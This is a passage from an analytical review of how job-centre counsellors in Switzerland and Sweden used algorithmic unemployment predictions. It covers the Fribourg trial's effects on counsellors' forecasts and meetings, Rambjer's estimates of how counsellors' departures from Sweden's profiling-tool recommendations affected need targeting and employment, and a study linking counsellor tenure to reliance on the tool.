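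This calculation works best when the second forecast follows immediately. In Fribourg, the second forecast came about three months after the first according to Arni and Körtner, or about two months according to Arni's registry entry. By then, the counsellor had learned other things about the jobseeker. If a similar counsellor who saw no prediction raised her forecast from 120 to 130 days, only 10 of the 20 days in the example are due to the prediction, and the corrected weight is 10/80, or about 0.13.

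Arni and Körtner use the same idea in their theoretical model:

updated forecast = λ × first forecast + (1 − λ) × prediction

λ is the weight on the counsellor's own forecast, and 1 − λ is the weight on advice. The paper reports the average change in counsellors' forecasts, in days, and compares cases with and without a prediction, but it does not estimate λ.

On average, counsellors' forecasts fell by about eight days more when they had seen a prediction, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If one counsellor raises a forecast from 120 to 140 days and another lowers one from 200 to 180, the average change is zero, even though both may have moved towards the prediction.

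The results for short and long predictions are more informative. Relative to the change in the control group, counsellors who saw a prediction of up to 90 days lowered their forecasts by about 24 days, and those who saw one of more than 180 days raised theirs by about three. First forecasts and predictions were almost uncorrelated, so dividing this 27-day difference by the average gap between short and long predictions gives a rough estimate of the weight on advice. The gap was at least 90 days, which implies an average weight of no more than about 0.3. If the gap averaged 200 days, the weight was about 0.14. The estimates are imprecise, and the true weight could be close to zero.

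It was reasonable for counsellors to give the predictions little weight, because the model was poor. Jobseekers whose predicted unemployment was ten days longer stayed unemployed only about 0.4 days longer on average, whereas those whose counsellor forecast ten more days stayed unemployed 3.3 days longer. Counsellors had already underestimated unemployment by 82 days on average, so lowering a forecast because of a short prediction probably made it less accurate.

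These results cover only the 1,174 jobseekers (37%) for whom counsellors gave both forecasts. People who found work quickly often had no second forecast. If predictions helped some jobseekers leave unemployment sooner, as the trial suggests, the jobseekers who remained in the two groups were not strictly comparable.

### More meetings for the easy cases

SECO wanted counsellors to give more help to jobseekers who were predicted to be unemployed for a long time, but counsellors instead arranged more early meetings with those predicted to be unemployed for a short time. When counsellors saw a prediction of up to 90 days, the chance of a second meeting within 30 days rose by about six percentage points. It hardly changed when the prediction was longer.

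The effect also depended on the counsellor's own forecast. The table, calculated from the published regression, shows by how many percentage points seeing the prediction changed the chance of an early second meeting.

| | Counsellor expected up to 90 days | Counsellor expected 91–180 days | Counsellor expected over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction up to 90 days | +12.9 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
| Prediction 91–180 days | +5.5 | −7.0 | −2.2 |
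| Prediction over 180 days | −3.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The increase in early meetings was largest when the counsellor and the algorithm both expected a short spell of unemployment. When both expected a medium one, early meetings became less common. Across all jobseekers, the chance of an early meeting rose by only about one percentage point, so counsellors seem mainly to have moved meetings from some people to others.

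Showing counsellors the predictions had no clear overall effect on sanctions, the number of applications required or the share of people placed in a programme. People predicted to have short spells of unemployment were more likely to leave unemployment for work within three months and within 12 months if their counsellor had seen the prediction. Their later earnings were no lower, and they were no more likely to register as unemployed again. The extra attention may therefore have helped them, although the model was so inaccurate that many of them were probably not easy cases.

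### Competing explanations for the extra meetings

Arni and Körtner argue that counsellors wanted to avoid blame. Swiss offices are assessed partly on how quickly people return to work, and supervisors discuss results with counsellors. If the algorithm predicts 80 days and the person is still unemployed after 200, a supervisor may suspect the counsellor of doing too little. In the simplest version of their model, the effort needed to avoid this is:

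e = 1 − κp / b

Here p is the predicted duration, b is the duration the counsellor expects without extra effort, and κ is the multiple of the prediction that a supervisor will tolerate. Effort runs from 0 to 1 and shortens the expected duration by the same proportion. Suppose κ is 1 and the prediction is 80 days. A counsellor who expects 100 days has to shorten the spell by 20%. If she expects 200 days, she has to shorten it by 60%, and may decide that she cannot. This would explain why counsellors did most when both the prediction and their own estimate were low.

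The control group gives some support to this theory. Counsellors who saw no prediction did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work quickly, so they were not simply favouring easy cases. But the model assumes that supervisors looked at the predictions, which the trial did not test. The model also does not easily explain why the effect was larger when the counsellor expected a long spell of unemployment than when she expected a medium one, though this may be chance.

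A simpler explanation is that counsellors who already expected a short spell of unemployment became more confident that a quick meeting would help when the algorithm predicted one too. This would be selective adherence to predictions that confirmed their own view. Researchers could test this explanation against fear of blame by hiding the predictions from supervisors in some offices. If counsellors there still arranged more meetings for the same people, fear of blame could not be the main reason.

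The result also needs replicating, because only one of four counsellor actions, holding early meetings, changed clearly in response to short predictions. Arni registered the trial in June 2026, 12 years after the predictions stopped, so the registration cannot show which comparisons the researchers had planned in advance. Arni and Schiprowski had already reported in 2015 that optimistic predictions led to more intensive counselling, but they used data from the same trial.

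### Changing a belief and changing a decision

After seeing a prediction, a counsellor may update her belief about what will happen without changing her decision, or the reverse. If the prediction is 200 days, she may raise her forecast but offer the same course because no other has places. Her weight on advice is then positive, although her decision is unchanged. If her forecast is 120 days and the prediction is 80, she may keep her forecast but arrange an early meeting in case her supervisor asks about the prediction. Her weight on advice is then zero, although the prediction has affected the jobseeker's support.

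In the 2005 trial, the researchers knew which counsellors had opened a prediction and which programme followed, but not what the counsellors expected before or after seeing it. Some counsellors may have learned from the predictions and still made the same choice.

The Fribourg trial measured both counsellors' beliefs and their decisions, but it cannot show that new beliefs caused the new decisions. The extra meetings took place within 30 days, while counsellors made their second forecast two or three months after the first. A meeting that went well may have made a counsellor more optimistic, rather than her optimism leading her to arrange it.

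Neither trial found that predictions changed the use of programmes. The 2005 trial measured which programme counsellors chose, while the Fribourg trial measured whether they assigned any programme in the first 90 days. A meeting is easier to arrange than a programme, which requires a free place and may last for months. Counsellors may therefore act on a prediction they only half believe when the action is easy, but rely on their own judgement when it is harder.

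### What temporary use can show

Both systems ran for a limited time, which probably reduced their influence. Counsellors have little reason to learn a tool that may disappear within a year. They may also resist a pilot, hoping to prevent a permanent system. In Fribourg, counsellors largely refused to fill in the form until supervisors made it almost compulsory. They complained that it took too long and repeated information they already had to record. A permanent version could have replaced some of the existing paperwork.

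Permanent use could also make counsellors trust a tool less as they saw more of its mistakes. Arni and Schiprowski found no sign of this during the pilot, when the share of predictions that counsellors rated realistic stayed between 64% and 68%. But many jobseekers were still unemployed when the pilot ended, so counsellors had not yet seen how wrong some predictions would be. Managers could also start to use the predictions as targets, and counsellors might then act on them more often without believing them more.

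### Whether giving a forecast first changes deference

Asking counsellors for their own forecast before showing them the algorithm's, as AMS could have done in Austria, might make them more independent, but it might also make them reluctant to abandon an estimate they have just written down. The Fribourg screen could have had either effect, because it displayed both forecasts together and made any disagreement obvious.

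The trial cannot show which effect was stronger, because counsellors in both groups gave a forecast first. Researchers would need to randomise both whether counsellors give a forecast first and whether they see a prediction. Suppose seeing a prediction changed meetings by six percentage points when counsellors gave no forecast first, and by two points when they did. Asking first would then have reduced the prediction's influence by four points. To learn whether this improved decisions, researchers would also need to compare how jobseekers in the four groups fared. Asking counsellors for a single number would take much less time than the full Fribourg questionnaire.

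## Sweden: what happened when counsellors departed from recommendations

The Swiss trials compared counsellors who saw a prediction with counsellors who did not. In Sweden, every counsellor who assessed a jobseeker saw the algorithm's recommendation, and counsellors departed from it in about one decision in seven. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) estimates how these departures affected jobseekers' chances of employment.

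### How the tool reaches a recommendation

The Swedish public employment service introduced the tool in 2020 to direct support to people at high risk of long-term unemployment. The tool is a neural network, whose layers of calculation make it hard to see why a person gets a particular score. It estimates the chance of finding work within six months from 26 inputs, including age, country of birth, education, earlier unemployment and the median income in the person's postcode area. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the letters explaining the service's decisions to jobseekers, the training data covered 1.1 million profiles from a ten-year period.

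The service estimated that the tool classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. Poor data probably contributed to this modest result. When staff checked case files by hand, 20–25% of the files recorded a job or full-time course that was missing from the registers, so the model was trained partly on wrong outcomes.

Cut-offs turn the score into one of three recommendations. People with good prospects get "independent search" and look for work mostly alone, with digital tools. "Job-search assistance" means coaching from a private provider, and "intensive support" includes vocational training and language courses. In 2022 the cut-off for independent search was a score of 0.2 during the first 250 days of unemployment (180 days from September), and it was higher for people unemployed longer than that. Counsellors saw the recommendation but not the score,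 so they could not tell how far above the cut-off a jobseeker was.

### Rules that depended on the direction

In 2022 counsellors could freely move jobseekers between independent search and intensive support. They needed a committee's approval to move someone into job-search assistance against the recommendation. They could move someone out of job-search assistance without approval, but the service strongly advised against it, and they had to record a reason.

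*Too Far Away from the Job Market* cites interviews in which some counsellors said they were reluctant to ask for an exception because the group that decided on requests rarely approved them. The service probably restricted entry to job-search assistance for budgetary reasons, since it also adjusted the cut-offs to control the number of participants.

As in Poland, rejecting a recommendation took more work than accepting it. When a counsellor accepted a recommendation for job-search assistance, the software wrote the letter explaining the decision to the jobseeker, and the service told counsellors not to change the text. Counsellors who rejected the recommendation had to supply a reason themselves.

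Counsellors could also correct a jobseeker's data and run the tool again. When the tool had already profiled someone at registration, a new profiling at the first meeting changed the recommendation in 5% of cases. Some of these changes surely corrected mistakes, but counsellors may have made others to get the recommendation they wanted.

In April 2023 the service introduced a new model, which it reports is 74.9% accurate, and let counsellors override it in any direction without approval. Rambjer's estimates concern the older model and the stricter override rules.

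### How often counsellors departed

The table gives Rambjer's counts for 2022. They come from a slightly larger sample than the main analysis.

| Algorithm recommended | Independent search assigned | Job-search assistance assigned | Intensive support assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job-search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

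Rambjer groups job-search assistance and intensive support together as "a programme", and counts a departure when the counsellor chose a programme although the recommendation was independent search, or the reverse. On this measure, counsellors departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases. They departed from 9% of recommendations for independent search and 54% of recommendations for a programme.

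The overall rate overstates how closely counsellors followed the recommendations. The algorithm recommended independent search for about 90% of jobseekers, so a counsellor who ignored it and left everyone to search independently would have departed from its recommendations in fewer than 10% of cases. About two-thirds of the 16,666 people assigned a programme had not been recommended for one. Of all the jobseekers who were recommended for a programme, fewer than half were assigned one.

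Rambjer also looked at jobseekers close to the cut-off, a check that researchers could make in Portugal. The share of people assigned to programmes changes smoothly across the cut-off, even though the recommendation changes abruptly. In borderline cases, then, the recommendation had no visible effect on counsellors' decisions, much like the programme suggestions in the Swiss trial of 2005.

The service did not record the counsellor's final decision as a single item, so Rambjer had to infer it, mainly from whether the person started a programme within three months. If someone recommended for intensive support agreed on a course with the counsellor but found a job after five weeks, or waited four months for a place, the case would count as a departure. The 74% departure rate for that recommendation therefore probably overstates how often counsellors overrode it.

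### Greatest need or greatest gain

The Swedish government wants the service to prioritise people at high risk of long-term unemployment, but also to get more people into work. In their project description *Prediction versus discretion*, Fredriksson and Rambjer present this as a choice between supporting the jobseekers at highest risk and supporting those who would benefit most. An invented example with two jobseekers and one programme place shows how the two aims can conflict.

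| | Chance of work alone | Chance of work with the programme | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karin | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Johan | 45% | 65% | 20 points |

An algorithm that predicts risk perfectly would put the chance of finding work without the programme at 20% for Karin and 45% for Johan, and would give Karin the place. The programme would raise her chance to 25%, so the expected number of the two who find work would be 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. It would raise Johan's chance to 65%, so giving him the place would make the expected number 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85. The algorithm chooses the person who benefits less because it does not predict the programme's effect.

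That does not make Johan the right choice. A service may think it owes more to someone who will probably stay unemployed, even if the programme helps her only slightly. Rambjer expresses the choice as a weighted sum, in which the value of giving someone a place is:

value = α × (1 − y₀) + (1 − α) × (y₁ − y₀)

y₀ is the chance of finding work without the programme, y₁ is the chance with it, and α is the weight on need, from 0 to 1. Giving the place to Karin is worth 0.80α + 0.05(1 − α), and giving it to Johan is worth 0.55α + 0.20(1 − α). The two values are equal when α is 0.375. Karin should get the place if α is higher, and Johan should if it is lower.

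Ranking people by risk serves both aims only if the gain from a programme falls steadily as a person's chance of finding work rises. Rambjer notes that earlier studies mostly find larger gains among people at higher risk, but they compare broad groups, such as those above and below the median. The pattern can hold on average and still fail for many pairs like Karin and Johan. A counsellor who can recognise such pairs could improve on even a perfect risk prediction.

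### How Rambjer compared counsellors with the algorithm

The study covers 130,705 decisions by 892 counsellors about people who became unemployed in 2022. New jobseekers booked a time for a remote meeting, and the system assigned bookings to counsellors in no systematic order. Jobseekers could not choose their counsellor, so each counsellor should have seen a similar mix of people. The study excludes local offices, where this did not hold, as well as people under 25 and some who had previously been long-term unemployed.

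Rambjer judges how well counsellors served need by how many of the people they left to search alone soon found full-time work. A high share means the counsellors correctly identified who could manage without a programme. In the example, the share is 45% if Karin gets the place and Johan searches alone, and 20% if Johan gets the place and Karin searches alone. A counsellor who rightly picked Johan for his larger gain would score worse on need, and only a measure of total employment would show the benefit.

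The algorithm's result on need is harder to calculate. Some of the people it would have left to search alone went into programmes, so nobody knows how they would have managed without one. Rambjer estimates this from differences between counsellors, using a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed for decisions by American judges. Suppose that some counsellors leave 80% of jobseekers above a given score to search alone, and 60% of those left find work. Other counsellors leave 90%, and 58% of those left find work. Extending this trend to 100% gives an estimate that 56% of all jobseekers above that score would find work if left to search alone.

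Rambjer estimates how departures from recommendations affect total employment by comparing counsellors who often depart from them with those who rarely do. If jobseekers who happen to meet counsellors who often depart find less work, departures reduce employment on average.

### Worse on need, and no better on employment

Counsellors matched support to need less well than the algorithm. Among people left to search for work alone, the share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than if counsellors had followed the recommendations and left the same share of people to search alone. Only 20% of counsellors did better than the algorithm on this measure. Counsellors overall still did slightly better than random selection, by 0.5 points in the paper's results table, although the paper's text gives the difference as 0.5 points worse. The table is more likely to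 be right, because it also shows the algorithm 1.8 points above random selection and counsellors 1.3 points below the algorithm.

The service made the algorithm worse at finding people in need by setting cut-offs that rose with time unemployed. These shifted places from newly registered people with poorer prospects to people who had already been unemployed for months. Without the rising cut-offs, the algorithm's ranking would have been 2.8 points better than random selection instead of 1.8.

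Compared with no departures, the average departure rate lowered the share of people who found full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 2.5). Programmes can delay finding work, and counsellors used them more than the algorithm recommended, so this could explain part of the fall. But Rambjer attributes most of the fall to which people the counsellors chose, and the fall shrinks only slightly when people still in a programme are excluded.

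After 12 months the estimated loss was 0.7 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a small gain. Total earnings over the year were still about 3% lower. Only 44% of cases were followed for that long, and a long training course may take more than a year to produce a benefit.

Rambjer's separate six-month estimates suggest that when counsellors overrode recommendations, moving people into programmes reduced employment and moving them out increased it, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. The paper's conclusion that counsellors sent people to programmes that harmed their chances is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

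The counsellors who judged need better than the algorithm also had more jobseekers in full-time work after six months, 42.7% compared with 37.5% for the other counsellors. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because Rambjer selected these counsellors for how well the people they left to search alone did, and such people made up nearly nine-tenths of all cases.

### Why counsellors rejected job-search assistance

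Counsellors' recorded reasons for moving people from job-search assistance to independent search give some idea of what the counsellors knew. Rambjer estimates that 55.6% of jobseekers in general would find full-time work if they searched alone. The table compares this figure with the share of the people moved to independent search who then found full-time work.

| Recorded reason | Cases | Difference in full-time work within six months |
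|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| High chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| On the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Already getting help from a body run by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Jobseeker declined the offer | 195 | −32.0 points |

Three of the reasons, which account for 73% of the cases in the table, correspond to rules that made a person ineligible for a programme: having a job lined up, sitting on a company board and getting help elsewhere. A counsellor who rejected the recommendation for a company director with poor prospects did badly on Rambjer's measure of need, but she was applying a rule that the algorithm did not include.

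The 502 people whom counsellors thought likely to find work did so more often than the benchmark. This fits the evidence from Flanders that counsellors know things a risk score does not capture. Rambjer concludes that bad predictions alone cannot explain the counsellors' results, and suggests that counsellors tried to pick the people who would gain most but misjudged who they were. That is possible, but the 502 cases are under 3% of all departures, and most of these people had been unemployed for longer than the jobseekers behind the benchmark. Eligibility rules and jobseekers' refusals explain at least some of the departures more simply. Counsellors moved many more people from independent search into programmes, but they did not have to give a reason, so their motives for those moves are unknown.

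### Who got the programme places

The algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Counsellors sent 15.3% and 12.7% to programmes, narrowing the gap mainly by sending more Swedish-born people. Rambjer regards the algorithm's gap as bias because it was much larger than the difference in the two groups' average chances of work. Rambjer credits counsellors with reducing that bias.

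This definition of bias is open to question. Suppose that chances of work average 58% in one group and 50% in another, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in each. A programme for everyone below 30% would take in about 3% of the first group and 9% of the second, even if every prediction were perfect. A modest difference in averages can therefore produce a threefold gap, and counsellors who close it may be moving programme places away from people in greater need.

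More departures from the recommendations were clearly associated with lower employment within six months among Swedish-born jobseekers. For immigrants, the estimate was also negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two estimates do not clearly differ, so they do not show that departures harmed only one group.

### What has to be true for these estimates to hold

Both comparisons are valid only if chance alone decided which counsellor a jobseeker met. The evidence for this is good, because age, education, country of birth and the other recorded characteristics are strongly related to the algorithm's score but are hardly related to whether the person met a counsellor who often departed from it.

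The study also assumes that counsellors influenced employment only through the decisions it examines. This is more plausible here than in most job centres, because private providers gave the help and a separate unit checked job searches. However, counsellors also chose between types of intensive support. If those who departed from recommendations most often were also worse at matching people to courses, some of the lost employment would come from poor matching. Rambjer reports in the text a slight positive link between departing often and good results among programme participants, but the accompanying plot shows a slight negative one. A negative link would mean that the study overstates the harm from departures.

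The estimate of need depends on extending the line correctly to 100%. The extension is short, because counsellors left between 71% and 97% of people to search alone. Rambjer also tried a more cautious method, which assumes either the best or the worst outcome for everyone whose result is unknown. This gave a range wide enough to include both the counsellors' result and the estimate for the algorithm.

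*Prediction versus Discretion* is a working paper, and its estimates may change. The October 2025 version still has unresolved problems, such as references to missing tables and case counts that differ between tables. For now, it gives reasonable evidence that departures from recommendations made programmes less targeted at need, and weaker evidence that they kept some people from finding a job in the short run. It does not show that the service would do better without counsellors, because a service that followed every recommendation would also send people to programmes they could not join.

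### Longer service, less use of an earlier tool

In *Street-level bureaucrats, rule-following and tenure*, Assadi and Lundin (2018) studied a different Swedish tool, which the service introduced in January 2012. Counsellors asked new jobseekers a set of questions, and the tool recommended on a four-point scale whether to offer early support. Counsellors could override the recommendation in either direction but had to explain why in writing.

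The details come from a working-paper version, *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats* (Assadi and Lundin, 2015). In late 2013, Assadi and Lundin surveyed a random sample of 3,000 counsellors, received 1,970 replies and used about 1,500 of them. They also interviewed 23 counsellors and seven managers. In the survey, 69% of counsellors said they always or almost always used the tool when registering someone, but only 37% said their decision matched its recommendation in more than half of cases.

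These answers suggest that Swedish counsellors disagreed with their tool far more than Polish counsellors did. Both services required a written justification, so that requirement alone cannot explain why Polish counsellors changed so few profiles. However, the Swedish figures are counsellors' own accounts, not an override rate. The tool was probably the early Swedish web application that saved no information, in which case there were no records to check the answers against.

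Counsellors with longer service relied on the tool less. With each extra year of service, they were about half a percentage point less likely to always use it. The chances that they considered its recommendation carefully or usually followed it fell by similar amounts. A counsellor with 20 years' service was about ten percentage points less likely to always use the tool than a new colleague. The decline was gradual over the whole career and was larger among men than women.

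In the interviews, experienced counsellors said that meeting many jobseekers had taught them to judge what a person needed. One said that if she thought someone needed help, "the outcome of the tool doesn't matter". New counsellors more often wanted support in making decisions, and one manager thought these newcomers had trusted the tool too much.

The survey questioned each counsellor only once, so it cannot show that experience changed their behaviour. Less confident counsellors may instead have left early. Staff who joined after January 2012 had also never worked without the tool. When Assadi and Lundin excluded them, the link with length of service weakened and remained statistically clear only for how often counsellors used the tool.

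The study did not test whether experienced counsellors were right to rely on their own judgement. In Rambjer's data on the later tool, counsellors who beat the algorithm on need had served for an average of 8.4 years and the others for 7.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experience may do little to improve these decisions when counsellors seldom learn how they turned out, and under the Swedish booking system a jobseeker's next meeting was usually with a different counsellor.
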